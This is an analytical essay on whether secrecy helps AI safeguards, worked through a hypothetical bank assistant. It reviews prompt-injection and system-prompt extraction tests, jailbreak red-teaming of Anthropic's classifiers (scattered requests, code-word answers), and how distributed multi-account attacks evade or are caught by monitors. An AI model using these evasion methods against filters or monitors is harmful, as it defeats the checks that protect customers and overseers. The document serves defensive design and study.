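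Bellovin and Bush's argument is strongest for flaws that the owner already knows about. A bank's secret list of blocked terms is not itself a known flaw, although it may contain some. Publishing even known flaws also helps attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on software flaws after full disclosure with attacks after more limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the possible targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack after the report. Critics of secrecy therefore have to show that publication helps defenders more than it helps attackers.

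### A cheap obstacle for a mass attack

The case for adding secrecy to other defenses is clearest in attacks that target everyone. Many websites run WordPress, a free publishing program that by default starts the name of each database table with "wp_". Suppose a criminal finds a flaw in a popular add-on and writes a script that attacks a million sites using the default names. One site's owner chose a different prefix when she set it up. Her site has the same flaw, but the script fails because it looks for a table that doesn't exist there, and it moves on to the next site.

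Changing the prefix took the site owner a minute, and it protected her without fixing anything. The criminal could write a better script that finds the prefix first, but if only 2% of sites have changed theirs, the extra work would gain him only those sites. If half of all sites changed their prefix, he would have a good reason to adapt, so this defence works partly because few people use it. It would do little against someone who wanted to attack her site in particular and could spend an afternoon on it.

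Many real attackers don't adapt. Security experts told Swire that knowledge about attacks often spreads surprisingly slowly. They described "script kiddies", who follow someone else's instructions step by step. If a step fails, these attackers may not know why, whereas a skilled attacker would find a way round it.

A bank could get similar protection by giving its assistant's tools unusual names, which would break an attack written for a supplier's default names. But this only helps if the bank still repairs its flaws as quickly as it would have otherwise. If the website's owner puts off updating the faulty add-on because her prefix has protected her so far, the prefix has made her less safe. Hall and colleagues call this a false sense of security.

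### How often an attacker can try

Programmers say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers in the Second World War learned that loose lips sink ships. Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief privacy counsellor in the Clinton administration, tried to work out when each side is right. His 2004 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, distinguishes four cases by how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders.

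| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military | Information sharing |

Publishing a map of a military base's minefield would help the enemy a great deal and the defenders little, since the defenders already have the map. Open-source developers, by contrast, expect that if they publish their code, strangers will improve it and attackers will learn little that they couldn't have found anyway. Decisions about sharing information, for example between the FBI and the CIA, are harder because disclosure could greatly help both defenders and attackers.

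Swire's 2001 draft uses the example of a pit covered with leaves to explain what determines an attacker's gain. The first trespasser falls in. If he survives, he won't fall in again, and if he can warn his friends, they won't fall in at all. A hidden trap therefore works best when attacks are few, attackers learn little from each one, and they can't share what they learn. The defender can also move the pits between attacks, so that knowing their old locations no longer helps.

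Attacks on computers are usually frequent and require little effort. Swire reports that the American military's computers were attacked more than 10,000 times a month. If all those attackers shared what they learned, a trap that worked only once would stop only one of them. A hidden camera is different because intruders can walk past it many times without learning that it is there. The bank's later review of large transfers works the same way, as long as customers never notice it.

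The same questions have very different answers for two of the bank's safeguards, the filter on its public chatbot and an emergency rule that freezes transfers to new payees when a certain number of customers send money to the same few accounts within an hour.

| | Chatbot filter | Emergency freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Thousands a month | Perhaps one in several years |
| What a failed attack teaches | That one wording doesn't work | Roughly where the freeze begins |
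| Sharing among attackers | Easy, on public websites | Unlikely outside one gang |
| Changes to the defence | A few times a year | After every use |

The bank should expect attackers to eventually find out what its filter blocks. The threshold that triggers a freeze is much more worth hiding, because a gang that knew it could stay just below it. Without that knowledge, the gang can't rehearse the theft without using up stolen accounts and alerting the bank. By the time the gang learns the threshold, the theft has failed and the bank can change it.

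The bank learns where its filter fails from thousands of attacks a month, but nobody tests the emergency freeze until the day it has to work. That is a weakness under the second part of Swire's model, in which he expects defenders to learn from attacks and improve. The bank would have to learn about the freeze from drills instead.

### Aitel's objection

Swire illustrated his model with a program that has twelve ways in, eleven of which freeze it permanently. He wrote that an attacker with only one copy would find it too risky to experiment. In *Re: New paper on Security and Obscurity*, a message to a security mailing list, Aitel (2004) called Swire's article "academic fluff" by someone who had never written an exploit.

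When Swire asked what was wrong with the example, Aitel explained that someone looking for flaws in a program normally runs it on her own machine. If a trap freezes it, she restores the earlier state and tries again, as often as she likes. She needs only one copy, and she finishes experimenting before she attacks anyone. Counting the attacks on a real target therefore misses most of her work. He considered programs that run on somebody else's computer, such as web applications, one of very few exceptions.

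Swire had said his theme was the difference it makes when an attacker can try repeatedly, and he took Aitel's explanation as support for it. I think that is fair up to a point. Although Aitel had shown that the example was wrong, he did so by pointing to unlimited attempts, the condition under which Swire says secrecy fails.

Many AI assistants fit an exception that was rare in 2004. Customers reach the bank's assistant over the internet and can't erase the bank's record of what they tried. Aitel's objection would still apply in full to an assistant built on a downloadable model, but not to the filter in front of it, unless the attacker had a good copy of the filter too.

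Another problem is that nobody knows what numbers to put into the model. In *Swire on Disclosure*, Shostack liked the article but thought it hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt. Defenders who guess too low make bad decisions, such as assuming that a secret will hold for weeks. Swire agreed that this is often hard to estimate. His model uses only high and low ratings, so the bank can use it to see that hiding its emergency freeze is more worthwhile than hiding its filter, but not to decide whether hiding the filter is worth a month of an engineer's time.

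### Who goes looking for flaws

Swire examines what attackers learn when they attack. In their October 2026 paper, Park and Park use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people choose, to study who attacks in the first place. They describe their work as the first rigorous model of security through obscurity.

The players are people who search systems for flaws. Good searchers report what they find, and bad ones exploit or sell it. Anyone can freely examine an open system, but examining a closed one involves obstacles, such as the work of reconstructing its design or the risk that its owner will sue. Each searcher chooses one system or none, and the first to find a flaw in a system wins its prize.

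When several people search the same system, each person's chance of finding a flaw first equals their share of the group's combined skill. Four equally skilled searchers each have a 25% chance. Park and Park give well-meaning and malicious searchers the same range of skill, so neither group has an advantage in ability. The groups differ in what they stand to gain, because selling a flaw or using it for extortion usually pays much more than reporting it.

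In the simplest version, with two searchers and two systems, a searcher chooses the closed system if

V × (p_C − p_O) > k,

where V is what the prize is worth to her, p_C and p_O are her chances of winning the closed and the open system, and k is the cost of examining the closed one. Suppose the closed system is less crowded, so she has an 80% chance of winning there and a 50% chance at the open one, and the cost is $10,000. To a bad searcher who could sell the flaw for $100,000, the extra 30 percentage points are worth $30,000, and she pays the cost. To a good searcher who would earn a $20,000 reward, they are worth only $6,000, and she goes to the open system.

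These choices affect each other, since every searcher who switches makes one system more crowded and the other less so. Park and Park therefore look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no searcher could expect to do better by changing only her own. They prove that if the prize is worth at least twice the cost to a bad searcher, the winner, if there is one, is more likely to be bad in a closed system than in an open one.

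Their main theorem covers many searchers and many systems, which may differ in value and cost. Individual searchers can now differ too, so some good ones may care more about winning than some bad ones, but bad searchers must have more to gain on the whole and be relatively more common among people with the most to gain. If the expected number of searchers is large enough, then in every equilibrium any closed system is more likely than any open one to be won by a bad searcher, and less likely to be won by a good one.

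Suppose, for illustration, that there are 80 good searchers and 20 bad ones, all equally skilled, and that 8 of the good and 12 of the bad are willing to take on the added difficulty of a closed system. The closed system then has 20 searchers, 60% of them bad, and the open one has the other 80, 10% of them bad. The closed system has the higher share of bad searchers because secrecy deterred 90% of the good ones but only 40% of the bad. Since all the searchers are equally skilled, each system's share of bad searchers is also the chance that a bad searcher finds its flaw first.

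Park and Park also estimated how many searchers are enough, assuming that a fifth of them are bad. If bad searchers gain twice as much as good ones on average, 6 to 28 searchers are enough, depending on the cost of the closed system and the spread of skill. If they gain only about 5% more, the range is 15 to 4,303. Park and Park had ChatGPT calculate these numbers and checked them with a separate program. They describe the numbers as very conservative, so the true requirement may be much lower. A popular chatbot easily has that many people probing it, but an internal tool at one bank may not.

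### Secrecy that slows the search

In this model, someone searching a system alone always wins it. The model allows secrecy to keep searchers away but not to slow those who remain, although defenders of secrecy say that slowing them is its main effect. The invented numbers can be extended to include such a delay.

Suppose each searcher of the open system has a 2% chance of finding the flaw in any month, and that secrecy cuts this to 0.2% for the closed system. The owner repairs the flaw as soon as a good searcher reports it. The chance that somebody finds the flaw in the open system within a month is 1 − 0.98⁸⁰ ≈ 80%, and the finder is bad in 10% of those cases. For the closed system, the chance is 1 − 0.998²⁰ ≈ 3.9%, and the finder is bad in 60% of those cases.

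| Time since release | Bad searcher first, open system | Bad searcher first, closed system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8% | 2% |
| 5 months | 10% | 11% |
| 1 year | 10% | 23% |
| 5 years | 10% | 55% |

Secrecy protects the system for about four months. After that, it does net harm, because good searchers have almost certainly found the open system's flaw by then, while the closed system's flaw remains and whoever finds it will probably exploit it. If the bank rebuilt its filter every three months, and each rebuild replaced the old flaws with new ones, secrecy would keep helping. A transport company that expects its cards to last ten years is much better off with the open design.

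These numbers depend on how much secrecy slows the search, and I chose a factor of ten only for illustration. If secrecy didn't slow the remaining searchers at all, the closed system would do worse from the first month, 20% versus 8%. The example still shows that Park and Park's theorem and the case for secrecy as a short-term addition can both be correct.

### Conditions of the theorem

The proof depends on at least a tiny fraction of good searchers being able to examine an open system without effort, such as people who come across a flaw by accident. If everyone has to make even a small effort, the proof may fail when the number of searchers becomes very large. Crowding then leaves only the people with the most to gain in either system, so the proportions of good and bad searchers in the two become more alike. Park and Park think open systems would still be safer with realistic numbers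 of searchers.

This condition matters for AI safeguards because reading a published policy is free, but testing a filter properly may require a paid account and weeks of work. A researcher whose testing breaks the company's terms also risks losing that account.

Park and Park count a system as more open if its owner documents it, promises not to sue researchers, or pays them for reports. Their result therefore doesn't show that a company has to publish its rules. The closed system is dangerous because the burden of examining it drives away more good searchers than bad ones. If its owner gave 40 more good searchers private access, the closed system in the example would have 48 good searchers and 12 bad ones, and the share of bad ones would fall from 60% to 20%.

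The theorem also doesn't cover what happens after somebody finds a flaw. It predicts better security only if a report leads to a repair and the repair leaves fewer flaws to find. Rescorla looked for that improvement in ordinary software in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*. His data didn't support a substantial gain in quality, and he couldn't rule out that people go on finding flaws in a program at the same rate for years. A program can have so many flaws that fixing the reported ones barely changes an attacker's chances of finding another.

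A gap in a written rule fits the theorem well. If the bank published its privacy rule, a helpful reader might notice that it doesn't mention loans. The bank would add loans to the rule, and nobody could use that gap again.

The argument for openness applies much less well to gaps in a learned classifier. Suppose a program has 5 flaws and good searchers report 4. After the repairs, an attacker has one left to find. Now suppose a classifier wrongly allows 10,000 different kinds of message and good searchers report 400. Even if retraining fixed all 400 without creating new errors, 96% of the gaps would remain, and an attacker would find one with hardly any more effort than before. Park and Park allow for a system with many flaws by treating the search as a series of games, but openness helps the defender in such a series only if the flaws run out or become much harder to find.

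However, a single report about a classifier can lead to a fix that covers far more than one message. When Anthropic restructured its safeguards after testers found a universal jailbreak, the repair may have closed many related gaps. So the theorem probably applies to classifiers when reports reveal a common cause, but has little bearing on them when each report only adds one more training example.

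### From open software to open AI

Hall and two colleagues had already argued in 2025 that AI developers could learn from the security field's experience with openness. One of those colleagues, Sunoo Park, also co-wrote the game-theory paper, so the two sources aren't independent.

Security researchers can't describe a complex system completely, so they build simplified models of it and its attackers, and use these to state which attacks the system should withstand and which it won't. Hall and colleagues think AI needs negative guarantees, which state what a system does not protect against, as much as positive ones. For example, the bank could say that its filter screens customers' messages but that it makes no promise about text hidden in documents they upload.

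The best-known argument from advocates of openness is that more people looking for flaws will find more of them. This requires a developer to invite people to look for weaknesses, act on what they report and accept that they will publish their findings, within limits that prevent harm. Advocates also point out that a flaw exists whether or not anyone has described an attack on it, and that publishing it teaches other designers what to avoid. Even publishing a flaw in a closed classifier could help other designers, because a company with a similar filter might learn from a gap that the first company never closed.

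Hall and colleagues also argue that openness matters more when people can't avoid a technology. Most people need a bank but can't judge its safeguards, so they need somebody they trust to be able to check them.

They are careful not to overstate what openness achieves by itself. They cite Schneier's warning that open-source software is safer only if people study the code and its developers fix bugs quickly, and a worry that the people who benefit from open software have too little incentive to maintain it. Both problems seem worse for a published AI rule set, which thousands of users may read out of curiosity or for advantage, but hardly anyone will read to improve it.

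Much of their paper gives other reasons for openness, such as detecting bias, checking a company's claims or telling authors how AI developers use their work. These may be good reasons to publish, but they don't show that publishing makes a filter harder to beat. A company may also mix up its reasons, telling the public that it hides its model's design for safety when it mainly wants to keep the design from rivals. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire argued in 2006 that the effect of disclosure on security is largely separate from its effect on competition.

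### What a rumour is worth

Most of this debate took place when a skilled person needed days or weeks to turn a vague hint into a working attack. In August 2026, the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argued that a rumour of a bug is now enough to find an exploit. Park and Park cite him on the growing risk from unrepaired flaws. They note that AI tools let more people find flaws, and much faster. Human developers still have to check the reports and deploy stable repairs, and are struggling to keep up.

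Faster searching can either raise or lower the value of a small disclosure to an attacker. Suppose a flaw lies in one of a program's 1,000 parts, and a rumour narrows it down to 10. A human expert can check one part a day and a group of AI agents can check 100, and either will recognise the flaw when they check the part that contains it. The table shows the chance of finding the flaw before the owner repairs it.

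| Time until repair | Searcher | Without the rumour | With the rumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Human expert | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1 day | AI agents | 10% | 100% |
| 10 days | Human expert | 1% | 100% |
| 10 days | AI agents | 100% | 100% |

If the owner repairs the flaw within a day, the rumour raises the agents' chance by 90 percentage points and the human's by only about 10. This is Madhavapeddy's point, and it suggests that a company should be more careful about small hints than it used to be. If the repair takes ten days, the human finds the flaw only with the help of the rumour, but the agents would have found it anyway. In that case, keeping quiet no longer protects the company, and only a faster repair would.

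A company that runs its own service can avoid part of this problem by fixing the flaw before disclosing it. When customers install the software themselves, releasing the fix reveals roughly where the flaw was, and many customers take weeks to install the fix.

The agents can search this quickly only if they have their own copy of the program. They need a customer's account for every message they send to the bank's live assistant, and the bank can close that account. AI can help an attacker choose better messages, and a hint about loans would help it choose, but the agents may run out of accounts long before they have tried all their ideas.

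## Safeguards that hold when the attacker knows the rules

If a small hint can be enough to find a flaw, the bank is safest when it designs its assistant for thieves who have already read the documentation. For an AI system, open design comes down to five steps:

1. Enforce limits and permissions in ordinary code outside the model.
2. Keep credentials and descriptions of who may do what out of the prompt.
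3. Show users no internal labels.
4. Build layers that judge different evidence, so that they fail on different requests.
5. Keep secret only what you can replace.

According to *OWASP's 2026 LLM Top 10*, an article from the security company Mend, OWASP's 2026 list opens with similar advice. Developers should stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool and instead design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when somebody fools the model.

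### OWASP's four remedies

OWASP's 2025 entry on leaked prompts recommends four remedies, and each prevents a different failure.

**Keeping sensitive data out of the prompt** prevents a leak from giving an attacker direct access. Sensitive data includes passwords and keys, but also database names, user roles and the permission structure. For example, if a server holds the password to a bank's customer database and the model only sends instructions to that server, the prompt contains no password to extract.

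**Prompts are unreliable for strict control.** Prompt injection can override instructions, so an attacker who finds the right wording can bypass a rule that exists only in the prompt. The bank can still use the prompt to set the tone or to tell the model when to suggest a phone call, because little goes wrong if the model ignores those instructions.

OWASP prefers to have an independent system inspect the model's answer before the user sees it, rather than rely on the model's training to keep its prompt private. An attacker who manipulates the model then still has to get the answer past a separate guardrail.

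The server should enforce permissions independently of the model, so that users can't gain the model's access. If the model could read every account and decided whom to tell, anyone who fooled it could read every account too. OWASP wants permission decisions to be deterministic, so that the same request always gets the same result, and auditable, so that staff can check afterwards why the server allowed it.

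When tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends using several agents, each with only the privileges its task requires. The bank could let one agent read uploaded invoices and give the transfer tool to another, so an instruction hidden in an invoice would reach an agent that can't order transfers. This separation matters more as companies connect models to more tools. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* cites that trend to explain why excessive agency, the risk of letting a model do too much, rose to third place in the 2026 list.

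Code can enforce a rule only if it can check exactly whether the rule was followed. A bank's server can add up the day's transfers, but it has no exact test for whether a message is part of a scam. The bank still needs a classifier for that, and the classifier will make mistakes.

### What survived 15,000 attacks

The April 2026 study *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* provides the strongest experimental support for checking answers outside the model. Researchers from Swept AI and the University of Michigan put three secrets (an authentication token, a database ID and an escalation code) into a system prompt, then tested nine configurations, from no defence to every defence combined.

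The attacker and the defender both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters switched off. In each round the attacker sent ten messages, scored the replies, and rewrote its most successful messages for the next round. Each secret that appeared in a reply added 0.3 to the score, the assistant's name added 0.1, and any run of seven or more words from the prompt added 0.05. Testing of each defended configuration stopped when a reply scored at least 0.9, roughly the score for revealing all three secrets, or after 500 rounds.

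| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Screening of incoming messages | Broke in round 39 |
| Security instructions in the prompt | Broke in round 49 |
| Separators around the user's text | Broke in round 84 |
| Priority levels for instructions | Broke in round 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | Broke in round 277 |
| All defences except the output filter | Leaked fragments, top score 0.10 |
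| Output filter alone | No leaks |
| All defences, including the output filter | No leaks |

A short test would have missed most of the leakage, because the scores usually stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped in a single round. After 25 rounds, for example, the prompt with security rules at both ends had leaked nothing worse than a phrase.

The output filter blocked any reply containing text from the prompt. The researchers tested it in three more runs alone and three with the other defences, each with 5,000 attacks, and found no leaks. They report a total of 15,000 attacks, but six runs of 5,000 make 30,000, so 15,000 would be the correct total for each configuration.

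The zero overstates the filter's protection because the filter and the scoring both looked for exact copies, so the filter blocked almost anything that could have counted as a leak. The researchers acknowledge that a paraphrased or encoded secret could have passed the filter and that the scoring would also have missed it. An attacker who knew how the filter worked would ask for the secret in one of those forms. The study therefore shows that code can reliably stop verbatim copies, which models often can't be trusted to do.

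The researchers also tested all the other defences together without the filter. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 leaked something, but the highest score was 0.10. A single secret would have scored 0.30, so no secret got out. The study therefore doesn't quite show that the filter was the only defence that worked.

Swept AI sells security testing for AI systems, and the study's abstract advises companies to restrict sensitive systems to trusted staff until tools like Swept AI have verified their defences. This is a reason to be cautious about how the company presents its results, but companies can follow its advice to keep secrets out of prompts wherever possible without buying anything.

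### One classifier for the whole exchange

Anthropic's classifiers have a harder task because they classify conversations by meaning. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, in which one classifier checked the user's message and another checked the model's answer. Both were trained on examples that a model generated from written rules on permitted and restricted content.

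Each classifier checked only one side of the exchange, either the prompt or the response. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of attack that exploited this. Some attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through a long, harmless text, so that the input classifier didn't recognise it. Others got the model to answer in code words that looked innocent without the question.

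In January 2026 Anthropic published its replacement, an *exchange classifier* that reads the question and answer together while the model is still writing. Knowing about this change helps an attacker little, since she now has to find wording that looks harmless when the classifier reads both.

Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five of the questions, it got at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. The paper reports that the new system's rate was 2.2 times lower, though these figures give about 2.1.

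The ratio is uncertain because there are so few cases. The new system received about a quarter of all the queries. If the two systems were equally weak, it would have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities by chance about one time in four. The attack times also suggest that the new system was harder to break. Four attacks got the old system to answer all eight questions, taking an average of 27 hours by the testers' own estimates. Only one attack did so on the new system, and it took 100 hours.

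The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the old pair. Anthropic later cut compute use to 3.5% of the old system's by screening every conversation with a very lightweight check and sending only about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in that version in about 198,000 attempts.

The testers knew some of the system's details. In the 2025 programme, Anthropic described the system's architecture to them, gave them the target questions, and told them which of their first answers had passed. The 2026 tests largely followed this protocol, and in later rounds testers also received sample questions with the criteria for scoring the answers. Cunningham and colleagues don't mention giving them the classifiers' written rules. The results are therefore better evidence about attackers who know the architecture than about those who know everything.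 Experts outside the programme also found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Layers that look at different things

The low-compute check in Anthropic's newest system is a *probe*, a simple formula applied to the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. The larger classifier reads the text. Both learned from the same examples, but their scores on attempted jailbreaks agreed less than the scores of two text classifiers did. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers.

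This fits Yang's finding that a list of fixed rules and an AI judge missed different actions, while two judges often missed the same ones. But Cunningham and colleagues measured the probe's advantage on a fixed collection of old attacks, so an attacker who tried to evade both checks might reduce that advantage.

A bank can also use evidence that doesn't depend on a message's wording. A scammer can reword a message until it passes the filter, but the bank can still see that the customer has never paid this account before, or that six other customers paid it this morning. To avoid detection, she would have to change her behaviour as well as her words. The bank should also have a separate team write the rules for each layer, or at least have someone check for topics that all the layers omit.

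### Measuring how much rests on secrecy

The bank can find out how much its safeguards depend on secrecy by testing them with two groups of equally skilled testers. One group receives all the documentation, including the prompt, the filter's rules and the descriptions of the tools. The other receives only what a customer would know. Everything else must be the same for both groups, including their attack tools, time, number of accounts and risk of losing an account. The bank should assign testers to the groups at random rather than have each tester attack first without the documents and then with them, because testers would learn from the first attempt.

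Suppose the bank compares two designs this way, with 20 testers in each group. A tester succeeds if she gets the balance of a dummy account that isn't hers.

| | Success without documents | Success with documents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 30 points |
| Design B | 3 of 20 (15%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5 points |

Design A stops 90% of testers without documents but only 60% of testers with them. That difference of 30 percentage points depends on secrecy, so the bank would lose it in a leak. Design B would lose only 5 points, but a bank that tested only without documents would choose A.

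Which design is better depends on how likely the attacker is to have read the rules. If that probability is q, she succeeds against design A with probability 0.10 + 0.30q and against design B with probability 0.15 + 0.05q. The two are equal at q = 0.2, so the bank should prefer B if it thinks q is above 20%. For a system prompt, q is likely to be higher than that, because attackers have extracted system prompts from most models.

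Twenty testers are too few to measure a difference of 5 points, which is only one person. The bank would need more testers or repeated trials before it concluded that design B hardly depends on secrecy. The gap also depends on how long the test lasts, because blind testers learn rules by probing. It might be much smaller after two months than after two days. The bank can use this change over time to estimate how long its secrecy would delay an attacker.

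The bank can also give some testers the filter's rules and others the prompt. If the filter's rules account for nearly all of the difference in the testers' success and the prompt for almost none, the bank knows to rebuild the filter.

Testers should attack the whole product. During Anthropic's 2025 tests, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a deployment error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this error.

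### Watching many requests at once

Some defences work mainly because an attacker has to make many attempts. The bank can compare requests over time, limit what each account can do, and fix gaps soon after somebody uses them. All three can still work against thieves who know about them, although each has drawbacks and limits.

Comparing successive requests can expose an attacker who never sends an obviously harmful message. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) presents AdvGuard, a monitor that checks only incoming messages for signs of gradual prompt extraction and answers suspicious queries with one standard refusal. It substantially reduced leaks in tests with two attacks that adapt each query to previous answers, but the tested models, such as GPT-2 and LLaMA 3.2, are much older than those in current products. An attacker who knew about AdvGuard could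 also try spreading queries over several accounts.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who splits a cyberattack across as many accounts as she likes, asking an AI agent in each to do one part. Each part looks harmless, so a monitor that checks one conversation at a time has nothing to flag. To detect the attack, the defender has to link requests across accounts.

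The best figures on how well monitoring can work come from a related problem, in which a competitor collects a model's answers through many accounts to train a cheaper copy. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) reports that monitoring across accounts caught simple campaigns in 86–100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms, while monitoring each account separately caught almost none. But some campaigns relay real users' questions, so their traffic may be statistically identical to ordinary traffic, in which case no monitor that sees only the queries could tell them apart.

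Even a low false-alarm rate produces many wrong accusations when thieves are rare. Suppose 50 of the bank's 500,000 customers are thieves, and a monitor flags 90% of the thieves and 2% of everyone else. It flags 45 thieves and about 10,000 honest customers, so only one flagged customer in 223 is a thief. A stricter setting that caught 60% of the thieves and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others would flag 30 thieves and 500 honest customers, or one thief in about 18. Neither setting is accurate enough to justify closing accounts automatically, but the bank could use the flags to decide which conversations staff read first, or to ask for an extra confirmation before a transfer.

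Classifiers that block messages have the same trade-off. The prototype in Sharma and colleagues' test withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks but also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's own chatbot. A later version, trained on rules about chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but the people who attacked the prototype never attacked this version.

Linking requests reduces customers' privacy, because the bank has to keep their messages, or summaries of them, and compare them with other people's. Customers tell a bank's assistant about debts, illnesses and divorces, and a thief who broke into the archive would get all of it. The bank can reduce the harm by keeping only what the monitor needs, such as the time, the topic and the number of refusals, and deleting these records after a few weeks. But an attacker who sends one probe a month would then leave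 little trace.

**Multiple accounts.** In the earlier example with three layers, an attacker needed 125,000 tries on average. If the bank suspends an account for the rest of the day after ten refusals, an attacker with one account would need about 34 years. According to *The Limits of Query Monitoring*, Anthropic has reported a copying campaign that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That many accounts could make 125,000 tries in one day, at five or six each, without reaching the limit. How well the limit protects the bank therefore depends on how well its identity checks stop attackers from opening many accounts. The limit also locks out honest customers when the filter repeatedly refuses their harmless questions.

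**Quick repair.** A thief who needs two weeks to find a gap in a bank's filter can use it for a month if the bank repairs the filter monthly, but for only a day if the bank repairs it daily. Sharma and colleagues designed their classifiers partly to make repairs quick. Developers can add a new kind of attack to the written rules, generate new examples and retrain. But a hurried rule may block honest customers or reopen an old gap. Sharma and colleagues recommend testing each new version for attacks it has become more vulnerable to, even if it looks better overall.

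Even with these defences, the bank still has a few things worth hiding, such as the exact number of refusals that triggers a review and the point at which the emergency freeze begins. Staff can change such numbers within an hour of a leak. The bank should write down who will change each one and practise doing it, because being able to replace a secret helps little if nobody knows how.

### The bank's assistant, redesigned

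In the original design, a thief asking about a stranger's loan had to get past a filter that didn't cover loans and an assistant that perhaps did. The bank's most useful change is to have the server decide which accounts a customer can see, instead of the filter or the assistant. In the new design, the tool for looking up balances and loans has no field for an account number. The server gets the number from the customer's login and checks its own records for shared accounts. Even if a thief persuades the assistant to tell her about her neighbour's loan, the assistant can't look it up. It no longer matters here that the privacy policy doesn't mention loans, because the server doesn't need a list of forbidden topics.

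The assistant drafts the transfer. The app shows the payee and amount on a separate screen that the model can't alter, where the customer confirms them. The server still applies the $2,000 limit. A separate agent reads uploaded documents and can't order transfers. A forged invoice could still put the wrong payee into the draft, so this depends partly on the customer reading the screen.

The filter remains, mainly to catch scams, and now reads questions and answers together. When it blocks something, the bank's software, rather than the assistant, sends the uniform refusal and a random reference number. The label OTHER_PARTY_3 goes only into the log. The assistant never receives it, so no one can get the assistant to repeat it.

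Suppose the entire prompt then leaks, along with the descriptions of the tools.

| What the leak contains | What a thief gains |
|---|---|
| Instructions on tone and topics | Almost nothing that a customer couldn't observe |
| The $2,000 limit | Nothing, since the bank prints it in its terms |
| Names and fields of the tools | Less probing to learn what the assistant can do |
| When to pass a customer to staff | Help in preparing a story for the staff |

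The last row shows that the leak can still help a thief deceive employees. A thief who knows which problems the assistant passes to staff can invent one and try to persuade an employee to act on it, so employees' actions need the same permission checks as the assistant's.

The leak gives her no access to anyone's money. If she has stolen a customer's password and phone, she can send up to $2,000 a day, but she could have done that without the prompt. The tool descriptions would help her much more if the server's code had a mistake. For example, a programmer might have left the payer's account number as a field for the model to fill in, with no check against the login. The leaked description would show her that field, and the first thing she tried would probably be someone else's account number.

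## What to publish, share or withhold about safeguards

The redesigned bank could survive a leak of its assistant's whole prompt, but it still has to decide what to disclose. It can publish some details, share others only with testers, and withhold others until it has fixed a related flaw.

Hall and colleagues describe two ways to handle a newly found security flaw. In *full disclosure*, the finder immediately tells the public everything, while in *coordinated disclosure*, the finder first warns the maker privately and publishes after a delay. They report a widespread view among security researchers that disclosure should happen in stages but end in publication. A company can likewise choose what to disclose about its own safeguards, to whom, and when.

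### Six kinds of detail

The table gives one reasonable set of choices for the bank.

| Detail | Example | Public | Vetted testers and regulators | Affected customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General principles | The assistant won't discuss other people's accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Existence of a layer | A filter screens messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exact criteria | The filter's privacy rule and its exceptions | A summary | Yes | The part that applied to her |
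| Thresholds | Staff review transfers above $1,500 | No | Yes | The reason for any action against her |
| Training data | Old scam messages | A description | A sample | Whether it includes her messages |
| Known weaknesses | The filter misses questions about loans | After the repair | At once | Sooner, if she can protect herself |

The bank can admit that the filter exists with little risk, since anyone whose message is refused can tell that something stopped it. Customers also have good reason to want to know that software screens their messages. The $2,000 transfer limit is a threshold too, but the bank can publish it because the server enforces it.

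Publishing a filter's training data needs more care, because the data would help an attacker copy the filter and may contain real customers' messages. Describing the examples' sources and languages would let outsiders ask whether the filter works for, say, Polish speakers without seeing the messages.

The bank can close a gap in a written rule in an afternoon, so it makes sense to repair the gap before disclosing it. A classifier may always have gaps, so a bank that waits to repair them all might never disclose them. The bank can instead describe in general terms what the classifier may miss and keep the working examples private.

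Delaying publication protects only details that go out of date. The bank can publish last month's random inspection schedule because it reveals nothing about next month's. But the privacy rule probably changes little from year to year, so publishing last year's version would disclose most of this year's.

### What developers publish

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine AI developers using evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index covers system prompts and behaviour specifications (documents describing how a developer intends its models to behave). It also records who has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

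| Developer | Publishes system prompts | Publishes a detailed behaviour specification | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | For its chat apps | Yes | Signed |
| OpenAI | No | Yes | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | No | No | Signed |
| Meta | No | Promised | Declined |
| xAI | For several Grok products | No | Signed the safety chapter only |
| Mistral | No | No | Signed |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | No | No | No public stance |

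Anthropic has published some of its prompts since August 2024. Its *System prompts* page explains that for current models the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which some chats use when web search is off. Other chats use unpublished versions. The published prompts also don't apply to the API, through which other companies build products on its models.

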